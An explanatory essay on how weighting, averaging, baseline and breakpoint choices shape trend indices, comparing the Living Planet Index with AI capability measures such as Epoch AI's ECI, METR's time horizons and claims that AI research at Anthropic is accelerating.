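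The unweighted result therefore mainly describes well-monitored animals in temperate countries, and Toszogyova's team acknowledges that the worst declines may be missing from the database. Estimating how the world's vertebrates are doing requires weights like the LPI's, but the estimate then depends heavily on a small number of tropical series.

### One viper population

Weights distort an index most when a group has hardly any data. From 1974 to 1977, the only data on land reptiles and amphibians in the Palearctic came from one declining population of the common European viper. When Toszogyova and colleagues removed that population's records for those four years, the Palearctic index rose over the whole period instead of falling.

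Suppose the viper population, which has 32% of the weight, halves in one year while all the bird and mammal populations stay level. The index falls to 0.5^0.32 = 0.80 of its previous value. Because the LPI multiplies each year's change by the previous value, every later value is also 20% lower than it would have been, however many reptile series join the database afterwards. If the viper had counted as one species among 300, the index would have fallen by 0.2%. More data on birds would not have helped much, because the effective sample size can't exceed ten when one species has 32% of the weight.

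McRae and colleagues replied that they have left this viper population out of the index since 2020, as they do with any population that has undue influence on the global trend. They objected that the example could mislead readers into thinking the viper still affects the published figures.

Toszogyova's team had already acknowledged the removal but called it a partial solution, because some other group will always depend on very few series. That seems right. Without the viper, the index is less erratic, but it has no data for those years on Palearctic land reptiles and amphibians, a group it is supposed to represent, so birds and mammals alone determine the regional trend.

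### Weights that nobody chose

The ECI's implicit weights favour the benchmarks that, as Epoch AI puts it, "carry the most signal". A benchmark's influence on the estimate of an AI model's capability is roughly proportional to:

α² × μ(1 − μ) / s²

Here α is the benchmark's discrimination, μ is the model's expected score, and s is the benchmark's typical noise at a score of 50%. One more ECI point raises the expected score by about αμ(1 − μ). Epoch AI assumes the noise is proportional to s√(μ(1 − μ)). Dividing the gain by the noise and squaring the result gives the formula.

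ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty but different discriminations (0.21 and 0.08). If the two are equally noisy, their relative influence depends on the model:

| Model's ECI | ARC-AGI's influence as a multiple of WeirdML's |
|---|---|
| 145 | 6.9 |
| 150 | 5.7 |
| 160 | 1.6 |
| 174 | 0.2 |

ARC-AGI counts nearly six times as much as WeirdML for a model at GPT-5's level, but a fifth as much for one at Claude Fable 5.2's level. Because models have particular strengths, part of a rise from 150 to 174 may come from this change in how much each skill counts. The change would be harmless if a single number fully described a model's abilities, since every benchmark would then measure the same capability.

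The way questions are grouped into benchmarks also affects their weights. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves is essentially the same as doubling its weight, although the questions haven't changed. Suppose a model's mathematics score implies an ECI of 160 and its coding score implies 150. If the two benchmarks count equally, the combined estimate is 155. If the coding benchmark's makers publish it as two separate tests, the estimate becomes (160 + 150 + 150) / 3 = 153.3. The model loses 1.7 points, or about six weeks of progress at the recent rate.

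Ho and colleagues were describing the original least-squares method. The current fit estimates each benchmark's noise, so it could give each half less weight for being shorter and noisier, but this would barely help. At a score of 50%, luck adds about 2 percentage points of noise on a test of 500 questions and about 3 on a test of 250. If the total noise is 10 points, which is Epoch AI's starting assumption for a typical benchmark, most of it comes from other sources, such as a model being unusually good at coding. Both halves share that error, so together they would have about 1.9 times the influence of the original test.

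Fitting individual questions instead of whole benchmarks would solve the splitting problem. But Ho and colleagues note that question-level results aren't available for many benchmarks, and counting every question equally would weight each benchmark by its number of questions. MMLU, with about 16,000 questions, would count about 320 times as much as a benchmark with 50.

Index designers can instead choose the weights openly. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for fields such as law and finance, which weight each capability by how often it appears in the field's real tasks. Consumer price indices similarly weight goods by how much people spend on them. But a task's frequency is an imperfect guide to its importance, since a lawyer may check a hundred routine contracts for every one that could ruin a client.

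### Three averages and three winners

Even with equal weights, the type of average can determine which model comes first. Here are three hypothetical models with their scores on three benchmarks:

| | Mathematics | Coding | Images | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 45 | 30 | **55.0** | 49.5 | 2.3 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 50 | 53.3 | **53.1** | 2.0 |
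| Model C | 36 | 54 | 54 | 48.0 | 47.2 | **1.7** |

Model A has the highest arithmetic mean because its 30-point lead in mathematics outweighs its deficits elsewhere. Model B has the highest geometric mean, which penalizes very uneven scores. Model C has the best mean rank because it comes first on two benchmarks, and ranks don't reflect the size of a lead.

The choice also affects the trend. If the models came out in alphabetical order, one a year, the arithmetic mean would show no new record after model A. The geometric mean would show progress in the second year and none in the third, and the mean rank would improve every year.

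Adding weaker models can also change which model has the best mean rank. Suppose two new models score 50 and 45 in mathematics and 20 on each of the other two benchmarks. Model C falls from third to fifth place in mathematics, so its mean rank worsens to 2.3. Model B's stays at 2.0, so model B now wins, although neither model's scores have changed.

Voting systems have the same problem. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treat AI models as candidates and tasks as voters, which lets them apply a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One is that the order of two candidates shouldn't depend on how a third is ranked.

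Zhang and Hardt then examined 18 existing multi-task benchmarks, seven that averaged scores and eleven that combined ranks. The more the ranking of models differed from task to task, the more irrelevant changes altered the overall ranking. A varied set of tasks measures more than a set of near-identical ones, but its overall ranking is less stable and depends heavily on the method of combining the tasks.

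In a 2025 follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave every model the same training on each benchmark's type of task before testing. The rankings from different benchmarks then agreed much more closely. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from how well developers prepared their models for each test. But an index of released models still has to include the effects of that preparation, because people use the models as released.

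Rankings of real models also change with the index. GPT-6 Astra held the ECI record until Claude Fable 5.2 appeared in November 2026. But when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro earlier that autumn, GPT-6 Astra was only joint third on Artificial Analysis's index. Willison (2026) reported scores of 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 53 for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon.

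### One ability or several

Weights matter less if all benchmarks measure nearly the same thing. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI tested whether they do, using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation.

The main component captured about half the variation. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for the science benchmark GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, so Burnham interpreted it as general capability. The next component, which Burnham called "Claudiness", had positive weights for multi-step tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights for video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values on it were all Claude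 models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

Claudiness was only slightly larger than the second component expected from random data. The analysis also filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they were. Earlier research doesn't settle the number of abilities either. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two 2023 studies of language models' scores, one by Burnell and colleagues that found three underlying factors and one by Ilić that found a single factor.

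Later data support part of the pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares the general and subject-specific ECIs of Claude models. Most generations of Claude did better in software than their general ECI predicted. Claude's weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general ECI. The subject-specific ECIs can't show whether coding or mathematics has improved faster, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

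Burnham offers two explanations for the dominance of general capability. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or many separate abilities may rise together because developers work on all of them at once. The benchmark scores would look much the same in either case, but the second possibility is a bigger problem for a trend index. If developers concentrated on coding, abilities that had risen together for years could start improving at different rates, and the trend would then depend on how much of the index measured coding.

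An independent extension of the ECI, published in 2026, gives each model four abilities instead of one:

expected score = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Each θ is one of the model's abilities, each a is how much the benchmark depends on that ability, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. The full version also allows for random guessing. The researchers wanted to analyze humans and AI models together. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse, so a single scale can't rank people and models correctly on both.

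They named the four abilities fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. By their estimates, the best models had passed every human group in science but were still behind human experts in fluid intelligence. The four-ability version also predicted left-out scores better than a single scale did.

Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs initially found different sets of abilities. To get consistent sets, the researchers had to assume that human experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

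The assumption about model families also affects trends, and where data are scarce, it can produce a rise by itself. The benchmarks that best define legacy question answering had no results for current frontier models, so those models' positions came from the assumptions rather than from tests. Anyone who combines the four abilities into a single trend line must still decide how much each one counts.

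### A tie on benchmarks and a gap at work

Reweighting can't help with skills that no benchmark in the index tests, because their weight is zero. Epoch AI had earlier proposed testing AI agents on tasks that people regularly do in their jobs, partly because benchmarks seemed to be hitting the same bottlenecks. Hong's November 2026 study applied this idea to Epoch AI's own work, with the results graded by hand against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

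Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on the ECI. On the work tasks, Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. If the tasks formed a benchmark with a discrimination of 0.1, that gap would correspond to nine ECI points, or more than seven months of progress.

None of the six models in the study fully met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Benchmarks with a single correct answer rarely test for these weaknesses.

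The tasks came from one organization, and people grading open-ended work can disagree, so the 17-point gap doesn't prove that Fable 5.2 is the better model for every job. But the gap is too large to dismiss as a small difference that the ECI's uncertainty could hide. Two models can reach the same index score with different strengths, and an employer may need only some of them.

### How far behind open-weight models are

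An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. How far it lags behind the best closed models matters for security, because users can remove its safeguards and its developer can't withdraw it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats this lag as the time defenders have to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

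The open-weight model GLM-5.2 lags Claude models by four months or nearly seven, depending on which of AISI's tests is used. On 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

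Other estimates vary as much. On the general ECI, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several later estimates, including one from a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. For December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated a lag from Artificial Analysis's scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Measure | Date of estimate | Lag |
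|---|---|---|
| General ECI | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ECI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | July 2026 | Nearly 7 months |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber ECI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Artificial Analysis scores | December 2026 | About 3 months |

The general indices give the shortest lags, and the more specialized tests mostly give longer ones. Because the dates and models differ, the table isn't evidence that the lag grew and then shrank.

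One reason could be that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily for well-known benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are private. Open models lagged by four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. Epoch AI also says that such tuning may lead the ECI to understate the gap. But the private benchmarks may test different skills, so the comparison doesn't prove that tuning is the cause.

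The same model can also rank differently on different leaderboards. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reports that this open-weight model came second on one general index, third on another and first in a contest for building web pages.

Even on a single index, the lag depends on how we convert scores into months. In the data behind Epoch AI's May estimate, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro, so its lag is five months if we count from the first closed model in the data to beat it. If we instead draw a straight line between GPT-5's score in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro's in November, closed models reached 151.6 in late September, and the lag is nearly seven months.

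## How the starting point and the breakpoint change the trend

Every trend has a starting date, and anyone who claims that a trend has sped up must also choose a breakpoint between the slow part and the fast part. Some choices of date change only how the line is labelled, but others can turn a doubling of the pace into almost no change.

### What a 1970 baseline leaves out

The LPI starts in 1970, so it leaves out earlier changes. Suppose one species had 10,000 animals in 1900, 1,000 in 1970 and 2,000 in 2020. Its series doubles and raises the index, although the species has only a fifth of the animals it had in 1900. A second species had 10,000 animals in both 1900 and 1970, and 2,000 in 2020. Both species lost 8,000 animals between 1900 and 2020, but the LPI counts the first as a doubling and the second as an 80% decline.

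This makes regions hard to compare. Part of the gap between the 94% decline in Latin America and the Caribbean and the 24% decline in Europe and Central Asia may come from the timing of the losses rather than their size, since many of Europe's losses came before 1970.

An early error also lowers every later value of the index, as the single viper population did. Suppose a few bad series caused a spurious fall of 20% in the 1970s. Without that fall, the index would now stand at 0.27 / 0.8 = 0.34, and the headline decline would be 66% instead of 73%. The average fall would be 2.1% a year instead of 2.5%.

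The same error would not affect the yearly changes after the 1970s. Someone who measured the decline from 1980 would still get the right answer, because the error lowers the 1980 and 2022 values by the same factor.

### Choices that only relabel the line

ZSL could call the 1970 value 100 instead of 1, and only the labels would change. It could also set the index to 1 in 1990, which divides every value by the same number:

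new value = Iₜ / I₁₉₉₀

If the index stood at 0.50 in 1990, for example, rebasing it to that year would change its latest value from 0.27 to 0.27 / 0.50 = 0.54. The shape of the line would be the same, but the headline decline would be 46% instead of 73%. Both figures would be correct for their own periods. A reader who missed the change of base year might think wildlife had recovered.

The scores assigned to the ECI's two anchor models likewise don't affect the ratio between the growth rates before and after a breakpoint. If Epoch AI doubled the distance between those scores, both rates would double. Percentage differences between scores, however, are not meaningful. A model that scores 165 is not 10% more capable than GPT-5, which scores 150, because a different zero point would give a different percentage.

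An error can change the level of METR's time horizons a lot with little effect on how fast they grow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. The people METR timed on the harder tasks may have been more skilled, which might change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

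### How much depends on GPT-4

An error in the first model's score tilts a fitted line. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the trend for models that don't reason at length begins with GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. It ends with GPT-4.5, which scored 137.6 in February 2025. The rate from end to end is:

(137.6 − 126.2) / 1.96 years = 5.8 points a year

The 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 120.8 to 130.1. The record's rate of increase between GPT-4 and the breakpoint would be 8.6 points a year if the true score were at the bottom of that range and 3.9 if it were at the top. Since the breakpoint, the record has risen by 14.9 points a year, measured from end to end. The uncertainty in GPT-4's score alone therefore means the later rate could be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.8 times the earlier one.

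If the first model is unusually strong, or its score is too high by luck, the early trend looks slow and ordinary progress afterward looks like an acceleration. A first score that is too low makes the early trend look fast, which can hide a real acceleration.

Epoch AI fits a line through all ten models that set a record among non-reasoning models, but this helps less than it might seem to. GPT-4 came out almost a year before the second of the ten, so it has far more leverage than any of the others. Refitting the line from different first models gives these results:

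| First model in the early trend | Early rate, points a year | Later rate (14.2) as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| LLaMA-65B (February 2023) | 9.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023), Epoch AI's choice | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 10.8 | 1.3 |

Meta's LLaMA-65B came out only 18 days before GPT-4, yet starting from it raises the early rate by half. It would be a poor choice, because GPT-3.5 had outscored it a year earlier. A purely mechanical rule would still pick it, since the standard ECI data leave out models released before 2023. Epoch AI relies on judgment instead and starts with GPT-4, which it considers the first genuinely frontier model in those data. The GPT-3.5 row supports that judgment, because going back another year barely changes the rate. (The GPT-3.5 score comes from an earlier fit of the index.)

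Claude 3 Opus is harder to dismiss as a starting point. It scored only 0.3 points above GPT-4, so starting with it leaves out nearly a year in which the record hardly rose. That lull seems to have been real. In the METR data that accompany Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4 has a time horizon of 5.4 minutes, and no model released in the next 13 months exceeds 8.6 minutes. Leaving out the lull would make the acceleration look too small.

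But the lull was in the record score, and other developers were improving quickly. Between July 2023 and July 2024, Meta's best score rose from 113.6 to 129.0, while the record rose by less than four points. OpenAI had pulled far ahead, and its competitors spent the year catching up, which is easier than reaching a score first. If we looked only at Meta's models, mid-2024 would look like the start of a slowdown, because Llama 4 Maverick added only four points by April 2025.

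### Where to divide the trend

The choice of breakpoint has an even larger effect. The rates in the next table all run from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The only difference is the record-setting model at which the first period ends and the second begins:

| Model at the breakpoint | Rate before | Rate after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 3.0 | 16.5 | 5.5 |
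| o1-mini (September 2024) | 7.0 | 14.9 | 2.1 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 9.3 | 13.4 | 1.4 |

Moving the breakpoint by six months shrinks the estimated acceleration from more than 5 times to less than 1.5 times. The rate is higher after the breakpoint in all three rows, so it is much more certain that the rate increased than by how much.

Researchers can let an algorithm choose the breakpoint. It fits two joined lines for each possible date and keeps the date with the smallest errors. Ho and colleagues used this approach in 2025 and found a breakpoint in April 2024. The rate after that date was 0.689 units a year, 1.95 times the earlier rate of 0.352. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 0.84 units apart on the 2025 scale and are 20 points apart on the current one, so the two rates correspond to about 16 and 8 points a year.

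The ratio fell just short of 2, the threshold Ho and colleagues used for declaring an acceleration. A strict threshold is awkward here because 1.95 and 2.05 are practically the same result.

### How often the method finds an acceleration that isn't there

Ho and colleagues also tested their method on artificial benchmark scores for imaginary models whose capability suddenly began to rise faster, to measure how long it took to detect the change. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months. Noise affected the detection time most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

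The method was much worse at identifying steady progress. In simulations of models with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. This false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window.

With a rate that high, many alarms will be false even if the method never misses a real acceleration. Suppose researchers apply it to 100 separate periods, and progress speeds up in 20 of them. The method would give 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones (38% of the other 80 periods), so only about 40% of its alarms would be correct.

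Part of the reason is that the algorithm tries every date and picks the one where the scores bend most, and random errors will usually make them bend somewhere. The rule also depends only on the ratio of the two rates, not on how uncertain that ratio is. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

The simulations show that a ratio near 2 from this method is, on its own, weak evidence of a real break. They don't give the exact probability that the 1.95-fold break of 2024 was spurious.

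### From 8 and 15 points a year to 6 and 14

Epoch AI has since repeated the analysis on the current scale, with more models and different rules:

| Analysis | Early rate | Later rate | Ratio | How it divides the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | about 8 | about 16 | 1.95 | Best-fitting date, April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 | Best-fitting date, April 8, 2024 |
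| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 | Non-reasoning and reasoning models |

For the second row, Epoch AI extended the data back to December 2021, which gave 17 record-setting models, and tried 5,000 possible breakpoints. Resampling the data gave a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio, which excludes 1, the value for a constant rate. Two lines also scored better than one in 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the criterion penalized the extra complexity.

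The date was much less certain. Its 90% interval ran from March 17, 2023 to August 19, 2024, ending before OpenAI released the first reasoning models on September 12, 2024. If reasoning models caused the acceleration, the fitted date is too early.

One likely explanation is that the two fitted lines had to meet. A fit with that constraint can't represent a sudden jump, so it spreads the jump over time by starting the faster line earlier. The September 2026 analysis doesn't require the lines to meet, and on the day o1-mini came out, its line for reasoning models is 4.7 points above the other. At the earlier rate, a gain of that size would have taken almost nine months.

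A second explanation is a date in the data. The older dataset gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and a release date of May 2024. The newer one separates two versions of the model, with a score of 127.2 in May and 132.7 in September. The old entry probably combined the later version's score with the earlier version's date. That would have created a record in May that no model had actually set, and it would tend to pull the breakpoint toward the spring. (New benchmarks also arrived during 2024, which could bend the line for reasons unrelated to the models.)

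Between the second and third analyses, both rates fell, but the early rate fell more, so the ratio rose. The 2026 analysis leaves out models from before 2023. Those models had added a steep rise at the start, from 104.0 in December 2021 to 118.6 in March 2022, but their scores had very wide intervals.

The newer analysis also classifies models by type, which extends the early trend to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Five of the ten models in that trend came out after o1-mini and scored below it or below later reasoning models, so they set records only among non-reasoning models. If the early trend ended with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the last overall record before o1-mini, its fitted rate would be only 2.3 points a year. The ratio of 2.2 therefore compares reasoning models with non-reasoning models. The overall record sped up by more than that, partly because of a one-time jump in scores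 when reasoning models arrived.

### Eight curves and four measures

A more flexible curve always fits the same data more closely, so a better fit doesn't prove that the rate changed. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI used a stricter test, comparing how well each curve predicted models that were not used to fit it.

The researchers compared eight curves, the simplest of which was a single straight line. Others allowed a breakpoint, gave reasoning models their own line, or curved upward at different speeds. The fastest was a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date.

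For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how well it predicted later ones. They then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the test until the data ran out. They had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. They also checked whether leaving out one model would change which curve came first.

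A trend fitted to individual releases gives more weight to periods when developers publish small updates more often. The researchers also guarded against this by running the test on four versions of the data, including one that used the best score available each day and another that used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

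On the three measures that had accelerated (the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index), the best predictions came from fitting separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. There was a jump between the two lines, and the one for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. This is much better evidence than a breakpoint search, because the division was set by the arrival of reasoning models rather than by an algorithm choosing among dates. But the researchers knew by 2026 that reasoning models had mattered, so the division still partly reflects hindsight.

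The study could not determine the shape of the acceleration, because several upward curves predicted almost as well as the two lines on individual measures. The shape matters for forecasts because the rate stays constant after a single break but keeps rising on an exponential curve. The straight line through the 13 record-setters up to June 2026 is consistent with a single break.

On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML gives a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for such conditions. If so, the acceleration of 2024 came partly from a change in what developers trained for. But WeirdML's short baseline would also make an acceleration hard to detect.

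### METR's estimate for Anthropic

A second claim of acceleration, this time about one company, appeared in the autumn of 2026 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure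 were near 1.3 or 3.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 therefore understates the uncertainty, because it reflects only one analysis. A different choice of analysis can lower the ratio to 1.1, which is almost no acceleration.

The estimate uses more data than the ratios of 1.86 to 4.28 that Anthropic calculated when Claude Mythos Preview was its newest model, because METR could include models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz also considers these models important because, with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the rate never changed. The unreleased models don't fit that account.

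A jump combined with a smaller acceleration is also possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different sets of models and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one also matched the data quite well. METR's later trend rises by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. A jump of four points followed by a rise of 25 points a year would also add 29 points in the first year. The two descriptions would begin to separate only in the second year, when the total gain would reach 58 points on METR's trend and 54 with the jump.

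The baseline also affects what the result means. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR compared the recent rate with an average over the 19 months to October 2025. Within that period, the rate over any single year depends heavily on release dates. On the public ECI, Anthropic's best score rose by 16.9 points in the year to October 1, 2025, but by only 12.6 points in the year to November 1. No model released in October 2025 changed the record. The difference arose because an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, raised the starting score. Fitting a line through many models, as METR did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

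### When the answer has to be above or below two

Small changes in a ratio matter more when a company's safety policy depends on it. In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

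The uncertainty in such estimates is many times larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. A small change in the baseline can also bring the ratio to 2. If the recent rate is 29 points a year, the ratio is 1.9 with a baseline of 15.3 and 2.0 with a baseline of 14.5. "About two" would have been a better summary than "not yet two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

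Outsiders can't fully check either conclusion. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR also had limited access to internal systems and unreleased models. Readers can examine the AECI trend, but it may not be the evidence that persuaded METR.

### One acceleration or several

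Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations for the lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

A third possibility is that developers sped up at different times. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that the 2024 break came mainly from an acceleration at OpenAI, which set most of the records at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025. On this account, each company roughly doubled its rate of progress once, rather than the frontier doubling its rate twice.

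The public ECI data give this some support. The table shows how fast each company's best score rose:

| Period | OpenAI, points a year | Anthropic, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 to October 2025 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| October 2025 to July 2026 | 15.7 | 20.8 |

OpenAI's rate was nearly the same in both periods, while Anthropic's rose by half. But the comparison depends on one model, Claude Fable 5. If the second period ends on June 1, 2026, eight days before that model came out, Anthropic's rate is 16.2 and OpenAI's is 17.6. The table also ends before the two companies' November releases, which roughly tied for the record.

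The timing of a break affects what people conclude about its cause. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't be attributed to large-scale training for reasoning, which had the same effect at OpenAI a year earlier. METR tentatively estimates that AI's own contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. But METR also thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, when Anthropic's break begins. An acceleration can have one cause at the start and another a year later, and the AECI line can't separate them.

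By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to the news site Decrypt, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. The company attributed the above-trend score of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organizational investment. However, The News International reported in late November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

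An index that rises steadily for Google DeepMind doesn't contradict one that accelerates for Anthropic, because the companies may have sped up at different times or not at all. The two indices may also contain different tests. A steady line can also result from a late start, since an index that began after the company's first reasoning models would contain no slower period for comparison.

Internal records of real work provide another check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons predicted from ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the predictions were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap alone does not show how fast task length is growing, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026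 than the extrapolations implied. This is direct evidence against rapid growth on real research tasks, though a single release could greatly change a rate measured over only four months.

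## Whether one index point means the same across the scale

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before compares two rates in index points a year. The comparison holds only if a point gained in 2026 represents as much progress as one gained in 2024, which depends on what kind of scale the index is.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

"Cold, warm, hot" is an ordinal scale of temperature. It puts things in order, but it can't show whether the step from cold to warm is as big as the step from warm to hot.

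Celsius is an interval scale, so equal differences mean the same thing anywhere on it. Going from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same rise as going from 20 °C to 30 °C. But the zero is arbitrary, so 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C, and the ratio changes if you convert the same temperatures to 68 °F and 50 °F.

The kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, so 200 K is twice as hot as 100 K.

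A claim of acceleration compares differences, so it needs at least an interval scale. Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and the three models score 10, 20 and 30. Squaring the scores or taking their square roots keeps the models in the same order, but it changes the pace:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 10 | 20 | 30 | Steady |
| Squares | 100 | 400 | 900 | Speeding up |
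| Square roots | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | Slowing down |

If only the order means anything, all three rows are equally correct. On an interval scale, we may change only the zero and the size of the unit, so every new score is a + b × the old score. The ratio of the two gains then stays the same, because b cancels:

b(x₃ − x₂) / b(x₂ − x₁) = (x₃ − x₂) / (x₂ − x₁)

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress "twice as fast" as a baseline, a ratio that would have no meaning on an ordinal scale. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

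### Why the LPI doesn't have this problem

Animal numbers are on a ratio scale, so a population that goes from 100 to 50 has halved, whatever unit we count in. A proxy such as the number of nests also gives the right ratio, as long as the number of animals per nest stays the same.

The LPI's critics and producers disagree about whether the index should have been 0.71 or 0.37 in 2016. But they agree that a value of 0.37 means the weighted geometric mean of the monitored populations had fallen to 37% of its 1970 level.

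Capability has no such unit. Nobody knows what half of GPT-5's capability would be, or how to check whether another model has it. The comparison with the LPI fails here because ecologists have argued about how to average their measurements, but haven't had to ask whether a halving meant the same thing in 1975 as in 2015.

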